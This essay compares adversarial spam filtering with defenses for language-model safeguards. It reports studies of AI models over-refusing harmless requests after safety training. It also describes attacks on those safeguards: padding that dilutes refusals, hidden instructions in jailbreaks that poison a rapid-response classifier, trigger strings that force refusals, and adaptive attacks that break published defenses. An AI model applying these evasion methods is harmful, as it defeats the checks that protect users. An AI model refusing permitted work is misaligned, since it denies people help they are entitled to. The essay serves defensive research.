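Nelson and colleagues tested two defenses. The first, Reject On Negative Impact, measures how much each new message would harm the filter before training on it. They trained a small filter on 20 messages, once with the new message and once without it, and compared the errors on 50 other messages. They repeated this five times with different samples. Adding a dictionary attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while adding an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A cutoff between these values caught every attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

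The test missed focused attacks, because they harm an email that hasn't arrived yet. Messages already in the mailbox may show no damage.

The second defense adjusted the thresholds after an attack. If poisoning raises every message's score by a similar amount, spam still scores higher than legitimate mail, and new thresholds can separate them. With the new thresholds, SpamBayes never classified legitimate mail as spam and labeled only a moderate amount "unsure". But it labeled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the mail. The attack had evidently raised the scores of legitimate mail more than those of spam, which changing the thresholds can't reverse.

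### When a safeguard learns to fear the padding

A safeguard trained only on padded jailbreaks could make the same mistake as the poisoned spam filter, even if no attacker intended it. If those jailbreaks used long puzzles, for example, the safeguard might block a teacher who pastes in a worksheet.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a real update with a similar drawback. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Their technique did not rely on padding. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for this increase. It lists debugging and secure coding among the uses it doesn't intend to block.

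Bosco and Srinivasan measured false alarms caused by the text around a request. They trained a harm detector for Falcon-Mamba on harmful prompts and on harmless ones that sounded risky, then put new harmless prompts inside a jailbreak wrapper, a standard text that attackers place around a request. The detector flagged 78% of them. They then added wrapped prompts, both harmful and harmless, to the training data, which cut these false alarms to 0%. The new detector still caught every harmful prompt in the test, with or without the wrapper.

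The first detector was trained without any wrapped prompts and still flagged wrappers as harmful, so the 78% doesn't show that training on attacks causes false alarms. Adding only wrapped harmful prompts to its training data would presumably have made the problem worse.

They repeated the test on other models:

| Model | Wrapped harmless prompts flagged before | After adding wrapped examples |
|---|---|---|
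| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% |
| RWKV-6 | 0% | 0% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 100% | 0% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows show detectors that read different parts of the same model. The wrapper apparently changed the activations at the Mamba output in the same way as harmful content did, so extra training examples couldn't help a simple linear detector tell the two apart. The RWKV-6 detector seemed to have no problem with this wrapper, but it missed every harmful prompt inside a different one based on role-play. A detector that works with one kind of surrounding text may therefore not work with another.

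Chat models also refuse harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model refused such requests in 17.5% of attempts. The researchers generated four answers to each prompt and used one that wasn't a refusal as a training example, which left out the 9% of prompts that the model refused all four times. If refusals had occurred independently, only about 0.1% of prompts would have been refused all four times, so the method leaves out a group of prompts that the model refuses consistently. The model most needs good examples for those prompts, and another model or a person could write them.

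The wording of the refusals used in training matters too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 safety examples mixed with ordinary instructions. When the examples began with a stock apology and then explained the problem, the model answered only 39% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous. When the examples contained only the explanation, it answered 71%. It still complied with just 2% of the requests in one set of harmful prompts, although compliance on another set rose from 2% to 6%. With explanations that named the harmful action, the model answered 80% of the harmless questions, compared with 66% for generic explanations. This suggests training the model to respond to padded requests by explaining what is wrong with the payload, so that it is less likely to treat the padding as the reason for refusing.

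Classifiers that check answers can make the opposite mistake. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that in two training collections, answers to harmful prompts were almost always labeled "unharmful" if they contained a refusal phrase. Classifiers learned this shortcut, and adding a refusal phrase to a harmful answer could make them judge it harmless. In each case, the training data lacked examples of the misleading text with the other label.

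### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

An attacker can also cause false alarms without influencing training. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) describes an attacker who can change the standard text that an app adds to each user's request, for example through a software flaw. With access to the parameters of the classifier Llama Guard 3, the attacker could make it block more than 97% of harmless requests by inserting about 30 characters. Without such access, the attack made GPT-4o refuse less than 16% of harmless requests. Two existing defenses weakened the attack on the classifiers but reduced the classifiers' recall to below 30% and raised their false positive rates above 10% on ordinary traffic.

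The inserted text worked better on short requests than on long ones, possibly because the harmless text in a long request dilutes a false sign of harm, much as padding dilutes a real one.

Zhang and colleagues also poisoned models through fine-tuning. Twenty examples made GPT-3.5 refuse 78% of harmless requests that contained an ordinary-looking trigger sentence, but GPT-4o refused only 12.5%. The attacker needs control over the fine-tuning data, and both models are now old.

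A deliberate feature can create the same problem. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* describes a string that Anthropic published so developers could test how their apps handle refusals. Anyone who got the string into a document Claude read could make Claude refuse to answer until the app removed the string from the conversation. Anthropic had fixed this by May 2026.

### Poisoning a safeguard's updates

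The closest counterpart to Bayesian poisoning is an attack on the rapid-response method of Peng and colleagues, in which a language model writes many variations of each newly found jailbreak for the classifier to train on. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) hid instructions for that language model inside working jailbreaks. The model then wrote harmless texts of the attacker's choosing instead of variations, and these texts entered the training data labeled as harmful.

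The training set had 6,000 examples, half of them harmless. Poisoning 1% of it took only 18 jailbreaks, since each produced about three training examples. The classifier, Llama Guard 4, flagged every harmless multiple-choice question when the attack targeted that format, and 98% of professional law questions when it targeted that subject. The false positive rate averaged 77.8% across five targeted subjects and 4.7% on other subjects. Without poisoning, the rate was close to zero.

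This attack resembles Nelson and colleagues' focused attack, and a company could likewise use it to block requests that mention a competitor. But it doesn't need messages containing tens of thousands of words. Checking that each submitted jailbreak is genuine would not stop it, because the poisoned ones still work as jailbreaks, so the defender also has to check the generated examples.

Huang and colleagues tried two defenses. The first, a language model that screened jailbreaks before use, missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The second replaced the model that writes the variations with one trained to ignore hidden instructions, which cut the false positive rate on law questions from 98% to 0%. Huang and colleagues warn that a more adaptive attacker might get around this defense, since their own attack used fixed, handwritten instructions. They also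 argue that a rapid-response system can't combine fast adaptation, good generalization and resistance to poisoning. That seems too strong, given how well the second defense worked in the one case they tested, but they are right that generating variations from a few examples also multiplies an attacker's influence.

### What a sound update needs

The training data should include harmless texts with the same padding as the attacks. If a type of padding appears in 50% of harmful examples and 1% of harmless ones, naive Bayes gives it a weight of 3.91, enough to block a message by itself in the earlier example. If it appears in 50% of both, the weight is zero, so the padding can neither hide a payload nor cause a false alarm. A detector that averages over tokens would also need a better pooling rule.

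When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier, it described the harmless uses in detail in the rules and consulted outside experts before generating new training data.

Matching examples may not be enough to counter deliberate poisoning. In one test by Huang and colleagues, the training set already contained 3,000 ordinary chat requests labeled harmless, and the poisoned examples imitated such requests. At a poisoning rate of 5%, or about 300 examples, the classifier wrongly flagged 39% to 50% of ordinary requests, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% without poisoning.

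Developers also need to test each update on data that attackers can't influence. Bursztein recommends a fixed, carefully chosen set of attacks and normal content that every new classifier must handle correctly before release. To catch over-refusal caused by padding, the set would have to include long harmless texts, and the developer would have to report false positives separately by topic and format. If a poisoned classifier blocked 98% of requests about a product that appears in one request in 100,000, the overall false positive rate would rise by only about 0.001 percentage points, too little to notice.

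No fixed test can include every possible target, which is also why Nelson and colleagues' first defense missed focused attacks. Bursztein's other check, running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic, can help. Developers could group the requests whose verdict changed and look for a topic that only the new version blocks. They wouldn't have to guess the topic in advance, but someone would still have to decide whether the new blocks were mistakes.

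Bursztein also advises limiting how much of the training data can come from any small group of users or internet addresses, and giving less weight to people who submit many reports. This advice also applies to complaints about refusals, because a coordinated group could use them to teach a model to refuse less. With a limit of three jailbreaks per account, an attacker would need six accounts to submit the 18 poisoned jailbreaks, which isn't much of an obstacle because criminals buy and sell accounts in bulk.

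Such limits also slow the response to new attacks. Peng and colleagues' method could learn to block a jailbreak from a single example, so one person's submission could supply all the training data for that attack. If the developer waits for examples from several independent sources, poisoning becomes harder, but the jailbreak keeps working in the meantime.

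## What happens when each side adapts to the other?

Retraining responds to attacks that have already happened. A defender could instead try to predict how attackers will adapt to a new filter and prepare for that. Since 2004, researchers have studied this as a game in which each side looks for its best move against the other.

### The cheapest disguise and the filter's reply

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave each player a payoff. In simplified notation, the filter's owner and the spammer try to maximize

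$$U_F=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,u_F\bigl(C(A(x)),y\bigr),\qquad U_S=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\Bigl[u_S\bigl(C(A(x)),y\bigr)-W\bigl(x,A(x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here x is an original message and y is its true class, spam or legitimate. A(x) is the version the spammer sends, while legitimate senders send x unchanged. C is the filter's verdict on A(x), u_F is the value of that verdict to the filter's owner, and u_S is its value to the spammer. W is what the spammer loses by changing the message, such as a weaker sales pitch.

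The spammer's best strategy is to find the cheapest changes that get a blocked message delivered, and to make them if they cost less than delivery is worth. In the earlier example, "Cheap pills until Monday" scored 3.47 against a threshold of 2.20, so the changes have to lower the score by at least 1.27. Suppose delivery is worth 20 and the spammer has three options:

| Change | Reduction in score | Cost |
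|---|---|---|
| Add "meeting" | 1.61 | 1 |
| Replace "cheap" with a milder synonym | 1.50 | 3 |
| Remove "pills" | 3.00 | 25 |

Adding "meeting" disguises the spam with the least loss to the spammer. Removing "pills" would also get the message past the filter, but it isn't worth doing because the message would no longer sell anything.

The filter's owner can anticipate this. Suppose 3,200 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones contain the advertisement's four words, so the odds that such a message is spam are 32 to 1, as before. "Meeting" naturally appears in 32 of the spam messages (1%) and 5 of the legitimate ones (5%). The odds for a message containing it are therefore only 6.4 to 1, and the filter delivers it. Once the spammer adds "meeting" to the rest of the spam, all 3,200 spam messages contain it, but still only 5 legitimate ones do. The odds are now 640 to 1, so the filter should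 block the message.

In general, the owner replaces the natural frequency of a message x′ in spam with the combined frequency of all the originals that the spammer would turn into x′:

$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid \text{spam})$$

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost 1 for each word added or replaced. The table shows the results when wrongly blocking a legitimate message was ten times as bad as missing spam.

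| What the spammer can do | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by filter that anticipates the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Padding got every spam message past the ordinary filter, but designing the filter to account for padding fully restored its performance. Rewording was harder to counter, which matters for language models because jailbreaks often reword the request.

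Anticipating padding also cut wrongly blocked legitimate messages from two to none. In the example, all the spam now contains "meeting", so the filter can deliver the 95 messages that lack the word. But this works only while the spammer pads as predicted, because the filter would deliver the plain advertisement if the spammer went back to sending it.

The method assumes that both players know everything about each other, including the filter's word weights and the spammer's costs. Dalvi and colleagues thought this unlikely in practice, though each side could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek objected that it is also unrealistic for the spammer to know the original filter perfectly but nothing about the adjustment.

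Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep responding to each other, and the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Once spammers used a good word heavily, the next filter stopped treating it as good, so they dropped it. The filter after that was trained on little spam containing the word and treated it as good again. A filter that keeps its old training examples, as the Sangfor system does, should be less prone to this cycle.

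### What a spammer can learn from test messages

In their companion paper, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, replaced the all-knowing spammer with one who can only send test messages and see which ones arrive. This spammer starts with one blocked message and one delivered message. The goal is the delivered message that differs least from the ideal sales pitch:

$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\lvert x_i-x_i^{*}\rvert,\qquad \text{cheapest evasion}=\min_{x:\,c(x)=\text{delivered}}a(x)$$

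Here x* is the ideal pitch, a_i is the cost of changing feature i by one unit, and c(x) is the filter's verdict.

Lowd and Meek proved two results for linear filters, which add up weights and apply a threshold. If features can take any numerical value, the spammer can get as close as desired to the minimum cost. The spammer only needs to change the single feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost, and can find that feature by sending test messages. If each word is simply present or absent and every change costs the same, the spammer can find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. In both cases, the number of tests grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the size of the problem, including the vocabulary.

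The second result relies on improving a set of changes by dropping an unnecessary one or replacing two with one. Suppose the spammer gets the pill advertisement delivered by adding three words that each lower its score by 0.5. Dropping one would leave a reduction of 1.0, which is less than the required 1.27. Replacing two of them with "meeting" raises the total reduction to 2.11. The spammer can then drop the third word, which leaves one added word, the fewest possible.

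The search can also stop before reaching the minimum number of changes, but it never ends with more than twice that number. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most effective change would do more than the two least effective changes in the current disguise combined, so the search could still replace those two with that one.

The spammer can do this without fully understanding the filter, so hiding the filter's weights doesn't prevent easy evasion. Lowd and Meek proved that when a filter considers only whether words are present or absent, even working out whether each word counts for or against a message can be computationally intractable.

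On the Hotmail filters, the search did better than the theorem guarantees. More than half of the disguises changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and none changed over 50% more. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the search never found a starting point.

### Why random answers give little protection

A defender might try to frustrate this search by sometimes giving the wrong verdict at random. Lowd and Meek pointed out that the spammer can repeat each test and go with the majority. If each verdict is independently wrong with probability p, below one half, the number of repeats m needed to reduce the majority's error rate to δ is at most about

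$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\left(\tfrac12-p\right)^2}$$

If a filter randomly reverses 20% of its verdicts, a spammer can cut the error rate to about 2% by repeating each test nine times, and to below 0.1% with 39 repeats. The spammer has to send more test messages, but ordinary users get one verdict in five reversed. Randomizing only the borderline verdicts would do less harm, but the spammer could then infer from inconsistent answers that a message is close to the threshold.

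Randomness can help someone attacking a language model, because one useful answer may be enough. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one answer.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a defense that makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and takes a majority vote on the results. The defense raised the attack success rate on Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, from 24% to 38%. The researchers suspect that the altered characters left the request understandable but made it look less like the requests the model had learned to refuse.

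### Choosing a filter with the reply in mind

The order of moves matters. A mail provider has to put a filter into service before spammers can test it, so spammers see its move before making their own. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, used it to train spam filters. In simplified form, the filter's owner chooses weights w to solve

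$$\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_F(w\cdot\tilde x_i,\,y_i)+\frac{\rho_F}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad \tilde x_i=\arg\min_{x'}\Bigl[\ell_S(w\cdot x')+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert x'-x_i\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

The first expression is the ordinary training objective, which minimizes the filter's errors, ℓ_F, and keeps the weights small, but it uses the altered messages x̃_i instead of the originals x_i. The second expression describes how senders choose those alterations. They want a low spam score, which the loss ℓ_S measures, but a larger ρ penalizes changes to the message more heavily.

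In the simplest version, ℓ_S is the spam score. The sender's best reply then lowers the score by ‖w‖²/ρ, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a spam message has two suspicious features and ρ is 4. One filter weights the features 2 and 0, and another weights them 1 and 1, so both score the message at 2. The sender's reply lowers the first filter's score by 4/4, to 1, but the second's by only 2/4, to 1.5, so the owner should choose the second filter. This supports the earlier idea of spreading weight over many words, although the model unrealistically lets senders change a word by a fraction.

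An owner who moves first reveals the filter but can choose it based on how senders will reply. If senders have a single best reply to every filter, the owner does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves, where neither side gains by changing its move alone. This is because the owner could commit to the equilibrium filter and get the same reply. Brückner and Scheffer add that a Nash strategy has no guarantee if attackers can test the filter first, as spammers often can. Training for the worst case avoids that problem but can be too pessimistic, because spammers want to make money rather than cause as many filter errors as possible.

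Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 old messages from each of four email collections and tested them on later mail. Their best Stackelberg filter was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and worse in 5. Against a filter based on a Nash equilibrium, it was better in 16 and worse in 14. The Stackelberg filter gained little on a collection covering about three months, presumably because the mail had barely changed, and in another collection its advantage shrank as the training set grew. None of the senders were responding to these particular filters, so the test measured how well the filters handled changing mail more than how well they resisted a targeted attack.

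Brückner and Scheffer also used the model to predict how much spammers would change their messages. When they raised the model's penalty for changes 256-fold, the predicted number of added words per spam message fell from 14.6 to 0.8. A defender can therefore benefit from making spam harder to disguise, even if disguising it remains possible.

### Looking for improbable text

One way to raise the cost of padding is to block text that looks unnatural. A common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict:

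$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here P(x_t | x_{<t}) is the probability that the model gives token t after reading the earlier ones. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Some automated jailbreaks add strings of near-gibberish. Pratap and colleagues report that earlier researchers found a perplexity above 1,000 for nearly 90% of such strings.

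Lowd and Meek warned in 2005 that spammers could turn word lists into fluent text, and many jailbreaks are fluent from the start. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, and tested a perplexity filter on them with six open models and five thresholds. The perplexity score flagged none of the resulting 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The prompts were at least as predictable as ordinary ones, so any threshold low enough to catch them would also have blocked most harmless requests.

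The 3,000 records reuse the same 100 prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 different prompts would be. Zero detections in 100 prompts is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%. On the other hand, these prompts were already in circulation, and nobody had adapted them to the filter.

Padding can even hide gibberish from this kind of filter, because perplexity depends on an average over the text. Suppose 20 tokens each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, so their perplexity is 1,000. Adding 980 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20, lowers the perplexity of the whole text to about 22. Measuring perplexity in short windows would avoid this dilution, but it wouldn't help when the payload is fluent too.

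### Testing a defense against someone who knows it

A developer who releases a defense also acts before the attacker, yet researchers often test defenses on attacks collected before the defense existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defenses. When the researchers designed attacks for each defense, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of them.

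The 12 defenses included special instructions, training on known attacks, and separate detectors. Defenses trained on fixed attacks failed against new ones. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training gave meaningful robustness only when it included a continuing search for new attacks as the model learned. This suggests that a developer training a model to resist padding should keep looking for padding that still works, instead of preparing one large set in advance.

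Their recommendations for a fair test go well beyond a larger collection of prompts:

- The testers should know how the defense works and be free to design attacks for it.
- They should have plenty of computing power, because a defense that fails after a day on ordinary hardware isn't secure.
- Skilled people should attack it as well as programs. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively succeeded every time.
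- People should check the apparent successes, because an attack can fool an automated grader without producing a harmful answer.

For refusal dilution, testers would also need to choose the padding's length, topic and position, and check how often the defense blocks harmless texts of the same kind. Even then, if one search fails, as Bosco and Srinivasan's did against their harm-weighted detector, another might succeed.

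The results don't make the 12 defenses worthless. Nasr and colleagues tested each one separately and deliberately did not measure how hard it was to break. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. None of the 12 was designed specifically for refusal dilution.

### Where the games fit language models badly

The spam models use a simple measure of how hard evasion is, such as one unit per added word. Word counts are a poor measure for jailbreaks, because an attacker can add thousands of words of padding with almost no effort, while changing one technical term might ruin the answer. The attacker is limited instead by the effort required and any loss of accuracy in the answer, which a defender can measure only by running attacks.

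The attacker also has far more possible moves. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens, and many different wordings can express the same request. Dalvi and colleagues calculated the disguise that required the least change to a message, but a defender can't do that here. Lowd and Meek's guarantees for the attacker don't carry over either, because they apply to linear filters. For an arbitrary filter, finding the smallest change that evades it could require trying every possible message. This difficulty gives a language model only limited protection, because any prompt that works is enough for an attacker.

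Formal guarantees for defenders also hold only under specific conditions. The erase-and-check defense is guaranteed to catch a recognizable harmful request followed by a short added ending. Pratap and colleagues tested it on prompts that the guarantee doesn't cover, in which the harmful meaning was spread throughout the text. The attack success rate was 13.16% whether the defense erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, compared with 13.33% without any defense.

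Finally, real attackers share what they find, but the games treat them as one player or as separate players who each do their own search. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to develop and 1,000 people use it, that is about 25 seconds of work per person. Sharing also makes the jailbreak easier for the model's developer to discover, so an attacker who wants it to keep working has a reason to keep it private.

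### Has breaking the defenses become harder?

There is a strong case that attackers and defenders will keep adapting to each other indefinitely. Dalvi and colleagues' game never settled, and most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested failed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across a range of harmful requests) in every system tested. These jailbreaks drew out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

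But the effort needed to find them can change greatly. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. Experts needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system. For the second, they had to develop a new attack, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. A novice would probably need far longer.

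This comparison involves only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute found much less progress on other subjects, and some recent systems still failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks. Differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the institute attributes most of the variation to how much work developers put into their safeguards. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the developer can't patch copies that people already have.

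The earlier formula for the share of time that some trick works can be used to estimate what a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a jailbreak could do. Suppose attackers spend 70 expert hours a month on one system, and the developer closes each jailbreak three days after its first use. At 10 minutes per jailbreak, attackers would find 420 a month, and at least one would almost always work. At seven hours each, they would find 10 a month, or one every three days on average, and at least one would work 63% of the time. For that share to fall to 10%, each jailbreak would have to take attackers about 66 hours to find.

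These figures are based on the assumption that each new jailbreak takes as much effort as the last. If developers keep fixing weaknesses without reopening old ones, the remaining weaknesses may become harder to find, and the gains would last. But changes to the model could create new weaknesses, and more people could start attacking it.

Delaying attackers can be valuable even if they eventually succeed. The institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious users can easily exploit it. Governments and companies can use that time to strengthen other protections. The buffer is limited because systems with the same capability become cheaper to develop, and someone may release one with weaker safeguards.

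Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as automated attacks improve. If a program can search unsupervised overnight, a jailbreak might take only a few minutes of human time. Testers would also need to report how much computation the search used and how many requests it sent. A developer can limit those requests even when it can't recognize the attack from the text.

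## What reduced spam besides judging the text?

Besides a message's text, mail providers consider which computer and domain it came from and how people reacted to earlier mail from the same source. Padding the message with benign text changes none of this. If these measures caused much of the reduction in spam, similar ones might protect a language model when padding weakens its refusal.

### Two barriers before the inbox

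In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) followed spam from sender to sale. They infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers controlled by criminals (a botnet), by running eight of the machines that relayed its operators' instructions. They added test addresses to Storm's mailing lists and changed the links in some of its spam to lead to harmless copies of the advertised sites.

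In one campaign, Storm tried to send 347.6 million pharmacy advertisements, and mail servers accepted about 24% of them. The other 76% includes mail to addresses that didn't exist as well as mail from blacklisted computers, so it doesn't measure how much spam was blocked. Of every 100,000 advertisements sent to the test accounts, about 7 reached an inbox at Gmail, 2 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter with slightly looser settings than usual let through 131.

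Hotmail refused most of this spam at the mail server, while Gmail accepted much of it and then moved it to the junk folder. Even the decision to move a message to junk isn't based only on the text, since a filter can also consider the sender. So the data don't show how much content filtering contributed, and its contribution probably differed a lot between providers.

### Blacklists and reputation

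A blacklist contains the internet addresses of computers that have recently sent spam. The one that Kanich and colleagues monitored listed 4 to 6 million addresses at a time, all of which had sent mail to spam traps. Of the 40,864 computers in the Storm botnet that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive any instructions, and half of the rest were listed within an hour and a half.

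Most domains received less spam from a computer after it appeared on the blacklist. The blacklist may have caused the drop, but the domains' filters might also have learned to recognize the campaign in the meantime. Many small domains seemed to have no effective defense.

Spammers adapted to blacklists too. According to Kanich and colleagues, blacklists drove them to send mail through other people's infected computers, which led to the modern botnet.

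A reputation system gives senders a score instead of a yes or no. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006) describes one that classifies incoming mail using ratings of the sending domains. In a naive Bayes filter, such a rating could replace the first term of the score, which normally reflects the share of spam in all mail. If 99% of a domain's past mail was spam, that term is 4.60 instead of 0, and "Cheap pills until Monday" scores 8.07 instead of 3.47. The spammer then needs four more words like "Monday", instead of one, to get the message delivered.

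Padding a message with benign text can outweigh the sender's bad reputation if the filter just adds reputation to the message's score, but it has no effect if the server refuses the connection before reading the message.

### Proving where a message came from

A domain's reputation is of little use if anyone can forge the domain. The original email protocol doesn't verify senders, so a scammer can put a bank's address in the From line. Three standards address this:

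- SPF (Sender Policy Framework): A domain's owner publishes a list of the internet addresses that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks the sender against it.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail): The sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks with a key that the domain's owner publishes.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance): The receiving server checks that the domain in the From line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. The owner can ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

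DMARC closes a loophole in the other two. As *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) explains, SPF checks the return address, which most recipients never see. A scammer could put their own domain there, pass SPF, and still show a bank's address in the From line. This message fails DMARC because the two domains don't match. *Forward Pass* (2023) calls this comparison the alignment test.

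Legitimate mail can also fail these checks. If a university forwards a student's mail to Gmail, the mail arrives from the university's server, which isn't on the original sender's SPF list. A mailing list that adds a footer to each message breaks the DKIM signature.

Authentication also doesn't show that anyone wants the mail, since spammers can register a domain and pass all three checks. But eWeek argued that spammers who do this help defenders, because a verified domain can acquire a bad reputation.

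Adoption of the sender checks SPF, DKIM and DMARC was slow without pressure. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) tested 35 email providers and found that 16 performed all three checks, 15 used SPF or DKIM but ignored DMARC, and 4 performed none. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF records on 56.5% of 12 million domains. Adoption was faster under a mandate. According to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a 2017 directive raised DMARC adoption among US federal agencies from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months.

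### The rules for bulk senders

Large mail providers can impose such a mandate on everyone who wants to reach their users. Since February 2024, Gmail has required all three standards from anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* adds that marketing mail must offer one-click unsubscribing and that senders should keep the share of messages users report as spam below 0.1%. Senders whose share exceeds 0.3%, or 15 reports per 5,000 messages, can no longer get Google's help with delivery problems. In November 2025, Google began enforcing the rules more strictly, with temporary and permanent rejections.

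Google counts all mail from the same primary domain together, so a sender can't stay under the bulk-sender limit by splitting mail across subdomains. Google permanently treats anyone who reaches the limit once as a bulk sender.

Google's own figures suggest that requiring email authentication had a large effect. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reports that an earlier rule requiring some form of authentication cut the unauthenticated messages Gmail users received by 75%. Valimail, which sells email authentication, cites Google's figure for the 2024 rules in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*: a 65% reduction, or 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year.

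Neither figure measures spam. The number of unauthenticated messages falls when a company starts signing its newsletter or a spammer starts signing spam, even if both send as much mail as before. Google's headline figure can't show an effect either, because Google said Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware both before and after the 2024 rules.

Google also improved its text filtering in the same period. Wen (2024) says in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that users reported 35% fewer scams than a year earlier, and credits new security features, including a language model trained on spam. That model alone blocked 20% more spam than before. The independent studies measured how many domains and providers had adopted authentication, so they don't show how much spam it prevented.

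### Twelve million messages per sale

Spam is also vulnerable because it earns so little per message. The 347.6 million pharmacy advertisements brought 10,522 visits to Kanich and colleagues' copy of the site, and 28 visitors tried to buy something. That is one sale per 12.4 million messages. The orders came to $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages. (The site stopped working at checkout, so the researchers assumed that all 28 would have paid.)

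Renting a botnet to send the mail would have cost just under $80 per million messages, about ten times what the mail brought in. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam for themselves. Scaling up from the roughly 1.5% of the network they saw, the researchers estimated that the whole campaign might have earned $3.5 million a year. They warned against applying these rates to other spam.

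A spammer's profit per message is

$$\text{profit}=a\,s\,m-c$$

where a is the share of messages that reach an inbox, s is the number of sales per message that does, m is the spammer's share of each sale, and c is the cost of sending a message. If the spammer keeps half the price, the campaign earned $3.93 per million messages. Suppose sending a million costs $2. A defense that halves the share reaching an inbox then cuts earnings to $1.97, and the campaign loses money. A filter can therefore put a spammer out of business while still missing a lot of spam.

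### Three banks

Some of the same researchers later bought goods from spam-advertised sites to see who handled the money. They tried 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorized. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

Merchant accounts were harder to replace than anything else the spammers needed. Thousands of companies could host a website, and a new domain often cost less than a dollar. But a new merchant account took days or weeks to set up, and the researchers found no provider that offered one in less than five days.

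Brand owners then began making test purchases themselves and complaining to card networks such as Visa. Of the 48 merchant accounts that disappeared after a complaint, 69% belonged to sellers whose next payment went through a different bank, and 21% belonged to sellers the researchers could not buy from again. For the 185 accounts that disappeared without a complaint, the figures were 45% and 18%. Complaints thus mostly forced sellers to change banks, which was expensive because the old bank often kept a deposit, sometimes over $1 million. Sellers of pirated software suffered more, and several closed.

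The sellers fought back. McCoy (2016) describes payment processors that tried to detect test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. Some pharmacies demanded a photo ID from new customers. But real customers disliked this, and one person who advertised for such a pharmacy complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. These evasions drove away paying customers, whereas a spammer loses almost nothing by adding a good word to a message.

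### Accounts instead of messages

The developer of a hosted language model can also look beyond the text, because requests come from accounts. Monitoring an account over time makes a weak detector much more useful. Suppose an attacker needs 200 attempts to find a jailbreak, and padding is so effective that a classifier notices only 5% of them. The chance that it notices none is

$$(1-0.05)^{200}\approx 0.00004$$

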